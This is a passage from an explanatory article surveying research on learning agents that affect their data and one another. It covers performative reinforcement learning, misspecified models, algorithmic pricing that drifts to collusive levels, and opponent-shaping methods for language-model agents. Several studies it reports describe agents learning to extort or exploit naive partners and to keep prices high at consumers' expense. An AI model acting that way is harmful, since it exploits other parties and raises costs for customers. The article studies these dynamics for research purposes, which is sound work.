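In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aimed for the optimal policy instead. Their method tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves towards the ones that earn more reward. The buyer could do the same by comparing order sizes after the sellers have adjusted. It would earn 120 by ordering 30 units and 105 by ordering 35, so it should order less.

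Chen and Huang proved that this reaches a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every state often enough. It also requires an added reward for acting randomly that is large compared with the environment's response. The resulting policy is nearly optimal for the combined reward, so an agent whose environment reacts strongly may have to act more randomly than is best for its actual task.

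### Wrong models that fit the data they produce

More data doesn't always correct an agent's model, because the agent's own choices determine which data it sees. In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo described where such an agent can settle, in what they called a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent considers a set of models, and possibly none of them is true. Its action is in equilibrium if it is the best choice according to the models that best fit the data which that same action produces. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

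Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

where P(y) is the true probability of outcome y under the agent's action and Q(y) is the probability according to the model. It is zero when the two match exactly.

Suppose the buyer is sure that each unit raises the price by 0.05, when the true figure is 0.1, and it learns only the starting price from data. It settles on 66.7 units. The actual price is then 106.7, so the buyer infers a starting price of 103.3 instead of the true 100. Under that model, 66.7 units is the best order, and the predicted price is exactly right every day. The buyer therefore sees no sign of an error, although it earns 222 instead of the 250 it could earn with the correct figure. A test order of 40 units would reveal the error, because the model predicts a price of 105.3 and the real price would be 104. But the buyer could correct the error only if its model let the 0.05 figure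 change.

Several models often fit the agent's data equally well. For example, a seller who always charges one price cannot distinguish between demand curves that agree at that price (Jin 2026, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*). Jin proved that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule comes to favour explanations that need fewer coincidences, and ones whose coincidences need not hold very exactly.

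In Jin's main example, a worker can explain a poor career in two ways. Either the worker has no ability, in which case circumstances don't matter, or the worker has some ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel out. The first explanation fixes one number and the second fixes two. As the number of observations n grows, the range of parameter values that fit nearly as well as the best shrinks in proportion to 1/√n around the first explanation and 1/n around the second. After 10,000 observations, the range around the first has grown about a hundredfold relative to the range around the second, although both explanations fit perfectly. The worker ends up blaming a lack of ability, whether or not that is the true cause.

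When the agent's actions affect its data, any action it settles on must be a best response to the explanations that this process favours. Sometimes no such action exists, so each action produces data that make another look better, and the agent cycles, much as retraining did between 0 and 300. Jin showed that this can happen even when the true model is among those the agent considers, though only in exceptional cases. An arbitrarily small error in the set of models can also change which explanation the process favours.

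Jin applies the theory to agents that act on a neural network's predictions, because many parameter settings of a network give the same predictions. The proofs assume exact Bayesian updating on unlimited data. Ordinary training only roughly resembles this, so whether trained agents favour the same explanations remains to be tested.

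## What happens when learning agents treat one another as part of the environment

The retraining examples assumed that those reacting to an agent follow a fixed rule. That assumption fails when the others are also learning agents, because their reactions change as they learn. A naive learner improves its policy as if the other agents were a fixed part of the environment. It estimates how well an action works from results against policies that the others may have since abandoned, so collecting more data doesn't necessarily make its estimates more accurate.

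Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied this problem in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). In one of their games, two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the same payoff:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents have no conflict of interest, yet they can easily miss the payoff of 11. While both still act at random, action 1 earns each of them −6.3 on average, and only action 3 has a positive average. Both therefore learn to play 3 and earn 5. B then discovers that action 2 earns 6 against A's action 3, and A then discovers that action 2 earns 7 against B's action 2. They stay there because if only one agent switches to action 1, it loses 30. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that kept track of the other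 agent's actions, and these could get stuck at a poor equilibrium too.

### When independent learning converges

Independent learning tends to converge when each agent's best action depends only weakly on what the others do. Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Each seller's best price is (10 + r)/4, which changes by only 0.25 when its rival's price changes by 1. If both start at 5 and keep responding to each other's last price, they charge 3.75, then 3.44, then 3.36, and approach the Nash equilibrium of 3.33.

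Learning can cycle when one agent gains from matching the other and the other gains from differing. If two such agents each choose heads or tails, and each plays the best reply to the other's last choice, they go through all four combinations and start again. It helps if they reply to each other's average past play instead. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two agents do this in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average play approaches an equilibrium, even if their individual choices keep switching.

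Two learning agents can also settle on an outcome that is bad for both. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting on each other, while those trained with more varied partners came to cooperate.

### Sellers whose models omit their rivals

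In pricing, ignoring the other agents can have the opposite result, with sellers charging as much as if they had agreed to cooperate. In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) analysed two sellers that set prices repeatedly. Each fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, leaving out its rival's price, and then charges the price that would earn the most if the line were correct.

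The outcome depends on what the sellers already know, as Hansen and colleagues explain in a summary of the results. In the example market, it works out as follows:

- **Each seller knows the slope, −2, and estimates the intercept.** The estimate absorbs the rival's effect and comes out at 10 + r. The seller charges (10 + r)/4, which is its best response, and prices converge to 3.33.
- **Each seller knows the intercept, 10, and estimates the slope.** When both charge the same price p, each sells 10 − p units and so infers a slope of −1. It then charges 5, the joint monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined earnings.
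- **Each seller estimates both.** Prices can settle below, at or above the Nash price, depending on where they started.

The last case is the most realistic, but it shows only that prices can stop changing at a chosen level. Cooper and colleagues constructed starting histories that produce this result, and did not establish which level sellers would normally reach.

### Why it matters whether price trials move together

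A seller that doesn't know its demand has to try different prices. If the two sellers vary their prices independently, the rival's average price is the same whether the seller charges more or less. The seller therefore learns the true slope of its demand, −2, and both sellers settle at a price of 3.33.

If the sellers' trial prices move together, each seller that raises its price by 1 loses two sales because of its own increase and gains one because of its rival's. It therefore estimates a slope of −1 and sets a price of 5. Each seller underestimates how much its own price affects sales because it attributes to that price a change that its rival partly caused, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Neither seller intends to collude or needs to know that it has a rival.

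Partial correlation gives intermediate prices. Suppose the rival's price is higher by k, on average, when the seller's own price is higher by 1. The seller then sees a slope of −(2 − k), and the two settle at a price of 10/(3 − k):

| k | Slope each seller sees | Final price | Earnings per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 2.50 | 18.8 |
| 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

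At a price of 5, either seller could raise its earnings from 25 to 28.1 by cutting its price to 3.75, so each has a best-response gap of 3.1. Both still earn more than they would at the Nash price, where the gap is zero, and their customers pay 50% more. An evaluator who found this gap could not tell from the prices alone whether the sellers were cooperating or had misjudged demand.

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove a general version of this result for any number of sellers. Each seller tries small price changes around its current price, fits a line to the latest batch of sales, and moves part of the way towards the price that looks best. If demand doesn't curve too sharply and rivals' prices don't matter too much, prices converge to a point where every seller acts as if its unseen rivals' prices would move with its own. This point is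 the Nash equilibrium if the trials are independent or if sellers include every rival's price in the fitted model. Including only some rivals' prices can make k negative even when all the trials are positively correlated, which pushes prices below the Nash level.

Trials might coincide for practical reasons. Light and Wang point out that online platforms limit how often software can update prices, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at the same times of day. Many sellers also use the same repricing services, and events such as Black Friday move many prices at once. But shared timing alone does not make k positive. If two sellers change their prices at midnight and each chooses at random whether to go up or down, k is still zero. It becomes positive if both use the same nights to test a higher price.

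### Independent algorithms that end up running the same trials

Trials can also become correlated when nothing outside the algorithms links them. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. Each seller had no costs and sold 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units, where p was its own price and r was its rival's, so the Nash price was 0.40 and the joint monopoly price was 0.80. Neither algorithm took the rival's price into account.

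Both sellers used a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several options pays best. In its basic form, it gives each price a score equal to

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current period and n is how often the seller has charged that price. The second term favours prices that the seller has rarely tried. The algorithm always charges the price with the highest score, so it makes random choices only to break ties.

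Hansen and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 2 million periods at each of seven noise levels and examined the last 1,000 periods. Three of the levels show the pattern:

| Random noise added to profit | Median price | Runs in which the two prices were within 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ±10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| Up to ±1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

A seller's true profit at the Nash price is 0.144 per period. High prices appeared even when the noise could be more than half as large as that profit.

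They also proved a result for two possible prices and no noise. If the prices in the example market are 3.33 and 5, each seller earns 22.2 when both charge the low price and 25 when both charge the high one. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 27.8 and the other earns 16.7.

1. In the first two periods, each algorithm tries both prices once. The sellers either use the same order or opposite orders.
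2. Both sellers now have identical records. If they used the same order, each recorded 25 for the high price and 22.2 for the low one. If they used opposite orders, each recorded 16.7 and 27.8.
3. Identical algorithms with identical records make the same choice in the third period, which keeps their records identical, and so on forever.
4. From then on, the sellers experience only joint high prices and joint low prices. The high price looks better, and the share of periods in which they charge the low one shrinks to zero.

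Large amounts of noise break this link by giving the sellers different records. Random trials also break it. When both sellers instead charged a random price 1% of the time and the price with the best average profit the rest of the time, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

### How far the result depends on the learning rule

Later work also found that the outcome depends on the type of randomness. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) analysed a wide range of algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each seller charges a high or a low price and sees only its own profit. If both sellers keep making random trials at a steady rate, they never settle on high prices. They sometimes do if the randomness fades over time, and they always do if both use the same deterministic algorithm. Adding a little randomness to how that algorithm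 breaks ties may not prevent this.

Permanent random trials are costly because the seller keeps charging prices it already knows to be poor. Douglas and colleagues note that the algorithms that can lead to high prices also perform best in the long run for a seller with no rivals. A developer who tests pricing algorithms on a single seller would therefore tend to choose one that can lead to high prices.

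Starting with independent trials doesn't guarantee competitive prices either. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied sellers that begin by setting random prices independently. Each seller then repeatedly fits a line to its own history and charges the price that looks best.

Suppose both sellers in the example market start with trials around 2.50. Because the trials are independent, each seller correctly learns a slope of −2 and raises its price to about 3.13. Since both prices have risen together, each then estimates a flatter slope from its records and raises its price again. Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial trials vary very little, the sellers eventually approach the joint monopoly price of 5. If the trials are centred between 3.33 and 5, the final price stays at that centre. Larger random variation in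 the initial trials weakens the correlation between the sellers' prices and brings those prices closer to the Nash level.

They also simulated this market, with all prices scaled down by a factor of five. Sellers that started at the equivalent of 3.30, just below the Nash price, ended up near the Nash price in about a quarter of 2,500 runs and near the monopoly price in the rest. Identical pairs of sellers can therefore reach very different prices by chance.

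Adding more sellers doesn't remove the effect. Baek and colleagues consider sellers whose average trial prices fall within a common, randomly placed range. For demand like that in the example, the chance that they start in a region that guarantees prices above the Nash level is at least 37.5% with two sellers and 42% with ten. This result depends on sellers starting at similar prices, because unrelated starting prices would be less likely to fall in this region with more sellers.

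Wu and Zeevi (2026) are more sceptical in the most recent reply, *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. They analyse two or more sellers who face noisy demand and make random changes to their prices throughout. They compare "oblivious" sellers, which leave rivals' prices out of their models, with "informed" sellers, which include them. If oblivious sellers reduce the random changes at the rate that suits a monopolist, prices settle at a level that varies from run to run. Simulations with the same settings ended near the Nash price, near the monopoly price and in between. If the random changes never fade, prices converge to the Nash level, but the changes keep costing the sellers money.

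Wu and Zeevi also find that sellers have a reason not to remain oblivious, although Hansen and colleagues had suggested that sellers might jointly gain from using a wrong model. An oblivious seller that experiments much more than its rivals learns to price well while the others lose money, which pushes them all to experiment constantly. An informed seller avoids this lasting cost and earns more than its oblivious rivals. Each seller is therefore better off including its rivals' prices in its model, and once they all do, prices converge to the Nash level.

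This makes lasting high prices less likely among sellers that review their methods, but it doesn't rule them out. Two oblivious sellers that have settled at a price of 5 each earn 25, more than the 22.2 they would earn at the Nash price, and neither can see from its own sales data that anything is wrong. Either could gain by switching to an informed model and undercutting the other, but someone would have to think of trying it.

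### What the field data show

Most of this evidence comes from mathematical proofs and small simulations. Baek and colleagues built a more realistic simulation from survey data on Boston rents, with 801 independently priced rental homes and 920 representative households. Rents ended up above the Nash level across a wide range of starting points, often within a few pricing rounds. But they assumed that the real rents were the Nash prices and that every home was priced with the method under study. The simulation therefore shows what the method could do in such a market, and is not evidence that Boston landlords charge too much.

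Hansen and colleagues examined the prices of 830 products on Amazon, which other researchers had collected every 25 minutes during parts of 2014 and 2015. For each product, they compared the two most prominent sellers. The correlation between the two sellers' prices tended to be close to either 0 or 1, much as in the simulations. For products with the steadiest demand, judging by variation in the number of new reviews, the two prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices.

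This pattern is consistent with the theory, but it could have other causes. For example, two sellers with the same supplier would change their prices together whenever their costs changed. Hansen and colleagues could not observe costs, sales or which algorithms the sellers used, and they do not claim that their mechanism caused the pattern.

A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Douglas and colleagues cite, found that prices rose in two-station markets when both stations adopted pricing algorithms. This is more direct evidence that algorithms can raise prices. But petrol stations display their prices, so the algorithms may have been responding to each other's prices rather than ignoring them.

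### Traders that both gain from a higher price

Learning agents can also push up the price of a financial asset, though for a different reason. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market with two agents. A market maker decides how strongly each trade moves the price, and a market taker decides how much to buy or sell. A trade's effect on the price grows with the square root of the quantity traded. Each agent tries to increase its wealth, measured as cash plus shares valued at the current price.

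Suppose each agent holds 50 shares at a price of 100, and the taker buys one share from the maker for 101, which raises the price to 101. Neither agent gains or loses on the trade itself, because the share is now valued at what the taker paid. But the 50 shares that each agent held before the trade are now worth 50 more in total, so both agents are richer on paper, although nothing about the asset has changed.

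Both agents therefore learn to make purchases raise the price and sales leave it unchanged. If half the trades are purchases that raise the price by 1% and sales have no impact, the price rises by about 0.5% per round relative to its level without any impact. Foscari and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the noise, agents reach this kind of overpricing in finite time when they follow a standard learning method that repeatedly takes small steps towards higher wealth. In small simulations, agents starting from various points also moved towards overpricing.

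Unlike the sellers, these agents don't underestimate their own effect on the price. Their learning rewards them for raising it, because they value their shares at the higher price their own trades have produced. A better model of their market impact would not remove that incentive.

The result depends on the agents together holding a positive number of shares. In a prediction market, every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it, so a price rise that enriches one side costs the other the same amount. Foscari and colleagues predict that the overpricing disappears in such markets, but have not tested this on market data. Their model also leaves out outside traders, who might sell when the price looks too high. They present it as a proof of concept, not a forecast that real prices will rise without limit.

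## Training agents to account for their influence on other learners

A naive learner responds to what other agents do but ignores that they are learning from what it does. Opponent shaping means training an agent to account for how its actions change what other agents learn, whether or not those agents are opponents.

Researchers usually start with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2, so the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

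| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does. Over many rounds, an agent can base its choices on the other's earlier moves. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Against it, an agent that always cooperates earns 1 a round, while one that always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing after that. Two tit-for-tat agents are therefore at a Nash equilibrium if later rounds matter enough. Two agents that always defect are also at an equilibrium, and naive learners usually end up there because, early in training, neither agent's moves depend much on what the other just did, so defecting earns more.

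### How LOLA changes the gradient

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. Let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> be the agents' expected total rewards, each of which depends on both policies.

1. A naive learner changes θ<sub>1</sub> in the direction ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>, which raises its own reward if θ<sub>2</sub> stays fixed.
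2. But the other agent is learning too. If it is a naive learner, its next update is Δθ<sub>2</sub> = η ∂V<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>, where η is the size of its learning step. Since V<sub>2</sub> depends on θ<sub>1</sub>, so does this update.
3. A LOLA agent maximises the reward it will get after that update, V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub>). For a small update, this is roughly V<sub>1</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub> × ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>.
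4. Differentiating with respect to θ<sub>1</sub>, while treating ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub> as a constant, gives the direction in which the LOLA agent moves:

∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> + η × ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub> × ∂²V<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>∂θ<sub>2</sub>

The first term is the naive learner's gradient. The second is the product of how much the agent can change the other learner's next update and how much it gains from that change.

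For example, suppose agent 1 never cooperates after a defection but cooperates with probability r after agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 cooperates with probability c in every round. Over many rounds, agent 1 earns 2c − rc per round and agent 2 earns 2rc − c. The naive gradient for r is −c, so a naive agent learns to return cooperation less often. But agent 2's update to c is η(2r − 1), so agent 2 learns to cooperate more if r is above 0.5. LOLA accounts for this update by adding 2η(2 − r) to the gradient for r. With r = 0.2, c = 0.3 and η = 0.25, the naive gradient is −0.3 and the added term is +0.9. The total is +0.6, so a LOLA agent learns to return cooperation more often.

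If the agent assumes that the other agent learns much more slowly, with η = 0.05, the extra term is only 0.18 and r falls after all. The extra term is zero for cooperation that doesn't depend on the other agent's choice, because it doesn't change the other agent's update. LOLA therefore favours reciprocity but not unconditional cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs with exact gradients. When their results are converted to the payoffs above, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs averaged 0.83. When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner earned 0.46, so both did better than two naive learners.

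In the Coin Game, a harder test, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for every coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour, as it would have to outside a laboratory.

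LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. As *COLA* (2022) points out, this is wrong whenever both agents use LOLA, because each then expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addressed a different weakness, which was that LOLA's result depended on how the programmer parameterized the policy. Computing second derivatives remains a problem for large models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) says that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

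### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape other agents without second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much more total reward it leads to than the agent would get on average from the same situation. Many standard reinforcement-learning methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

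A<sup>1</sup><sub>t</sub> + βγ × (sum over earlier times k of γ<sup>t−k</sup> A<sup>1</sup><sub>k</sub>) × A<sup>2</sup><sub>t</sub>

Here A<sup>1</sup> and A<sup>2</sup> are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The agent adds up its own past advantages, giving older ones less weight, and multiplies the total by how good the current action is for the other agent. It learns to help the other agent when the interaction has gone well for itself, and to do the opposite when it has gone badly.

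Suppose helping has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the other learner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +2 in the previous round, the adjusted figure is −0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.12, and helping becomes more likely. With an earlier advantage of −2, it is −2.12, and helping becomes less likely.

The derivation assumes that the other agent tries to maximise its own reward and chooses each action with probability proportional to e<sup>βQ</sup>, where Q is the total reward it expects from the action. During training, the developer needs the other agent's rewards to calculate that agent's advantages, but the finished agent doesn't need them. Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the method doesn't push agents away from it once they reach it.

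In Duque and colleagues' largest test, seven agents saw their surroundings as images and shared an orchard where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained at length to exploit the others scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best other method scored 0.94. They reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

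Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models, mainly Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of their games, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent is given a rock-paper-scissors hand that the other can't see. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the claims. Two agents that always claim everything average 27.5 each per round, while two that always leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50 each.

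| Training method | Reward with an agent trained the same way | Reward against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on both agents' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Ordinary training produced greedy agents, which served as the opponents in the last column. Agents trained on total reward did best with cooperators but had no defence against greedy agents. Advantage Alignment agents gained somewhat less from cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to cooperate. This shows that the frozen agent's policy made cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish learner.

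The method isn't yet reliable on language models. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. All the language-model games had only two players.

### Learning as part of a longer game

LOLA and Advantage Alignment both rely on a formula for how the other agent learns or acts. Researchers can avoid needing one by combining many games into a single long trial, with the other agent updating its policy after each game. The shaping agent tries to maximise its total reward over the trial. The other agent's learning is then part of how the environment changes, so standard reinforcement learning can handle it. The shaping agent doesn't need access to the other agent's parameters, but the other agent's learning rule has to stay the same. This approach needs many games, because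 each trial has to contain many of the other agent's updates.

M-FOS (2022) used one network to play and another to adjust the first between games. A later method, Shaper, combined the two in a single network that remembers earlier games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues corrected an error in how such methods assign credit when the other agent learns from a batch of games played in parallel.

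Suppose a naive learner updates after every 100 parallel games. If the shaping agent defects once in one game, it gains 1. But the learner then cooperates slightly less, which lowers the shaping agent's payoff by 0.05 in each of the next 100 games, or 5 in all. A method that credits the action only with later results from the same game counts a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.05, so the agent keeps defecting. The corrected method, COALA-PG, counts the later losses across the whole batch.

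Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the longer-game approach to language models and called their version ShapeLLM. The shaping agent and the naive learner both ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters. A trial consisted of five games of 20 rounds each, with five copies running in parallel. Both agents learned by PPO, but the naive learner updated after each game and the shaping agent only at the end of the trial. The shaping agent's prompt included the last round's choices and a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far in the trial.

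They tested four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection paid 1 and mutual cooperation about 3. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and both do badly if neither does. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. The average payoffs per round were:

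| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaping agent | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The partner in the prisoner's dilemma could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaping agent therefore took advantage of a partner that learned badly, rather than making cooperation worthwhile for it. The partner used only 100 rounds of play for each update, and a better learner might have escaped. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce the effect.

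Whether the partner benefited depended on the shaping agent's own payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaping agent its highest payoff, every run ended in mutual cooperation. These experiments used one small model that answered with a single token, in games with two choices.

### How pressure to extort can lead to cooperation

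Shaping agents that train only with naive learners tend to learn extortion, which means rewarding the other agent just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeping most of the gains.

Suppose an agent cooperates 65% of the time after its partner cooperates and 5% of the time after its partner defects. With the payoffs at the start of this section, a partner that always cooperates earns 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3 per round, and one that always defects earns 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. A naive learner therefore learns to cooperate. The extorting agent then earns 2 − 0.65 = 1.35 per round, more than it would from mutual cooperation.

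If two such agents meet, they cooperate in only 12.5% of rounds and earn 0.125 each. But each now has a partner that reciprocates often enough to make cooperating more worthwhile. If one agent raises its chance of cooperating after its partner has cooperated from 65% to 85%, its own earnings rise to about 0.135 and its partner's to 0.19. The partner can gain in the same way, and each increase makes the next more profitable. Once both always cooperate after the other has cooperated, they earn 1 each.

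Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues found this sequence in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also trained shaping agents in a group that mixed naive learners with other shaping agents. Games with naive learners pushed the shaping agents from defection towards extortion, and games with each other pushed them from extortion towards cooperation. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the shaping agents ended up defecting.

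The same account explains why LOLA agents did worse when they looked further ahead. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current parameters. After a few simulated updates, that learner still behaves much like the other LOLA agent, so both kinds of pressure are present. After many updates, it behaves like an ordinary naive learner, so two LOLA agents try to extort each other and earn little.

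COALA-PG has also worked in a game that requires longer sequences of actions. In CleanUp-lite, two agents pick apples that grow faster when either of them cleans a river, and each can freeze the other for a while. COALA-PG agents froze each other less often, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with M-FOS. When paired with naive learners, COALA-PG agents left more of the cleaning to their partners.

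### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis and colleagues used in-context learning to produce the same pressures without simulating any agent's learning or lengthening the game. In-context learning means that a network adapts its behaviour to what it has seen so far while its parameters stay fixed. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game is, in effect, learning within that game.

Their agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds with the payoffs above. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed policies. Each fixed policy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents did not know which kind of partner they had and had to infer it from the partner's moves.

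Weis and colleagues found that agents learned to cooperate when they trained against both another learner and a variety of fixed policies, but learned to defect when they trained only against another learner. Both learning algorithms they tested gave this result. Variety alone was not enough, because the agents also defected when the researchers kept the fixed policies but told each agent which policy it faced, or that it faced another learner. An agent that already knows its partner's policy has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to shape.

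They also checked each stage of this explanation in turn:

1. An agent trained only against fixed policies learned to identify its partner within a game and switch to the best response.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. By cooperating selectively, it led the frozen agent to cooperate on unfair terms.
3. They then trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during a game, and updates to their parameters reinforced the change.

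This is the strongest evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce reciprocity without a special shaping method. The approach also requires less knowledge of the other agents than the earlier methods, although the developer has to supply a suitable range of partners. But the agents were small recurrent networks playing a single game, and with the standard algorithm, A2C, some pairs of extorting agents began to cooperate and later went back to defecting. In a game with a known last round, perfectly rational selfish agents would defect throughout, because nobody can punish a defection in round 100, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds is long enough for their small networks to treat the game as endless, but this might not hold for a more capable agent.

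Weis and colleagues expect the approach to suit large language models, which already adapt within a conversation. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training made these models greedy. However, they trained each model against itself, much as in the version without fixed policies. Training language models with a mixed pool of partners would test the idea directly.

### Training a firm to steady a market

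Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, trained a language model to keep a market stable. In their main game, five firms run by language models sell the same good to 50 consumers. Every day, each firm sets a price, buys stock at 1 per unit and pays 2 in overheads. Each consumer who shops compares a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

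The outcome depended heavily on the model. When consumers compared three firms over 365 days, 87% of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those running on GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. They undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. The firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and charged about 1.94.

Karten and colleagues first tried prompting firms to keep their price above cost whatever their competitors did. This worked well when each consumer saw only one firm. When consumers compared all five, at least 65% of firms went bankrupt, even if every firm had the instruction.

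They then trained Qwen 3.5 9B with REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model based on the results of whole episodes. The competing firms ran on a frozen copy of the original model. As survival improved, the training program gave the price-holding instruction to fewer of the five firms. Training ran for 27 iterations of 32 episodes and took about a day on one H200 graphics processor. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. The survival rate of firms without the instruction also rose, from 0% to 68%.

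The improvement among the other firms is evidence that a trained agent's restraint can change a whole market. But it doesn't show that the agent learned to influence other learners, because the competing firms could react to prices but their parameters never changed. Some of the gain may also come from the agent simply learning not to sell below cost. Doing so loses money on every sale whatever its rivals charge, so the agent could learn to avoid it without learning anything about its effect on them. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the agent among competitors that keep adapting.

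Prices in the stable market were higher than firms needed to cover their costs. With about 30 sales a day split among five firms, overheads add about 0.33 to the unit cost of 1, so firms would break even at a price of about 1.33. The trained market settled near 2. The overall score that Karten and colleagues use counts the market's survival as welfare but leaves out what consumers pay. The trained model ranked first of 20 on that score with 0.79, against 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.47 for the untrained Qwen model.

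### Agents that predict their own actions

Predictive Policy Improvement, one of the algorithms in the mixed-pool experiments, trains a single network to predict everything in the record of a game, including the agent's own actions. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its predicted behaviour towards the moves that score well. After each batch of games, the researchers retrain the network on all the games so far.

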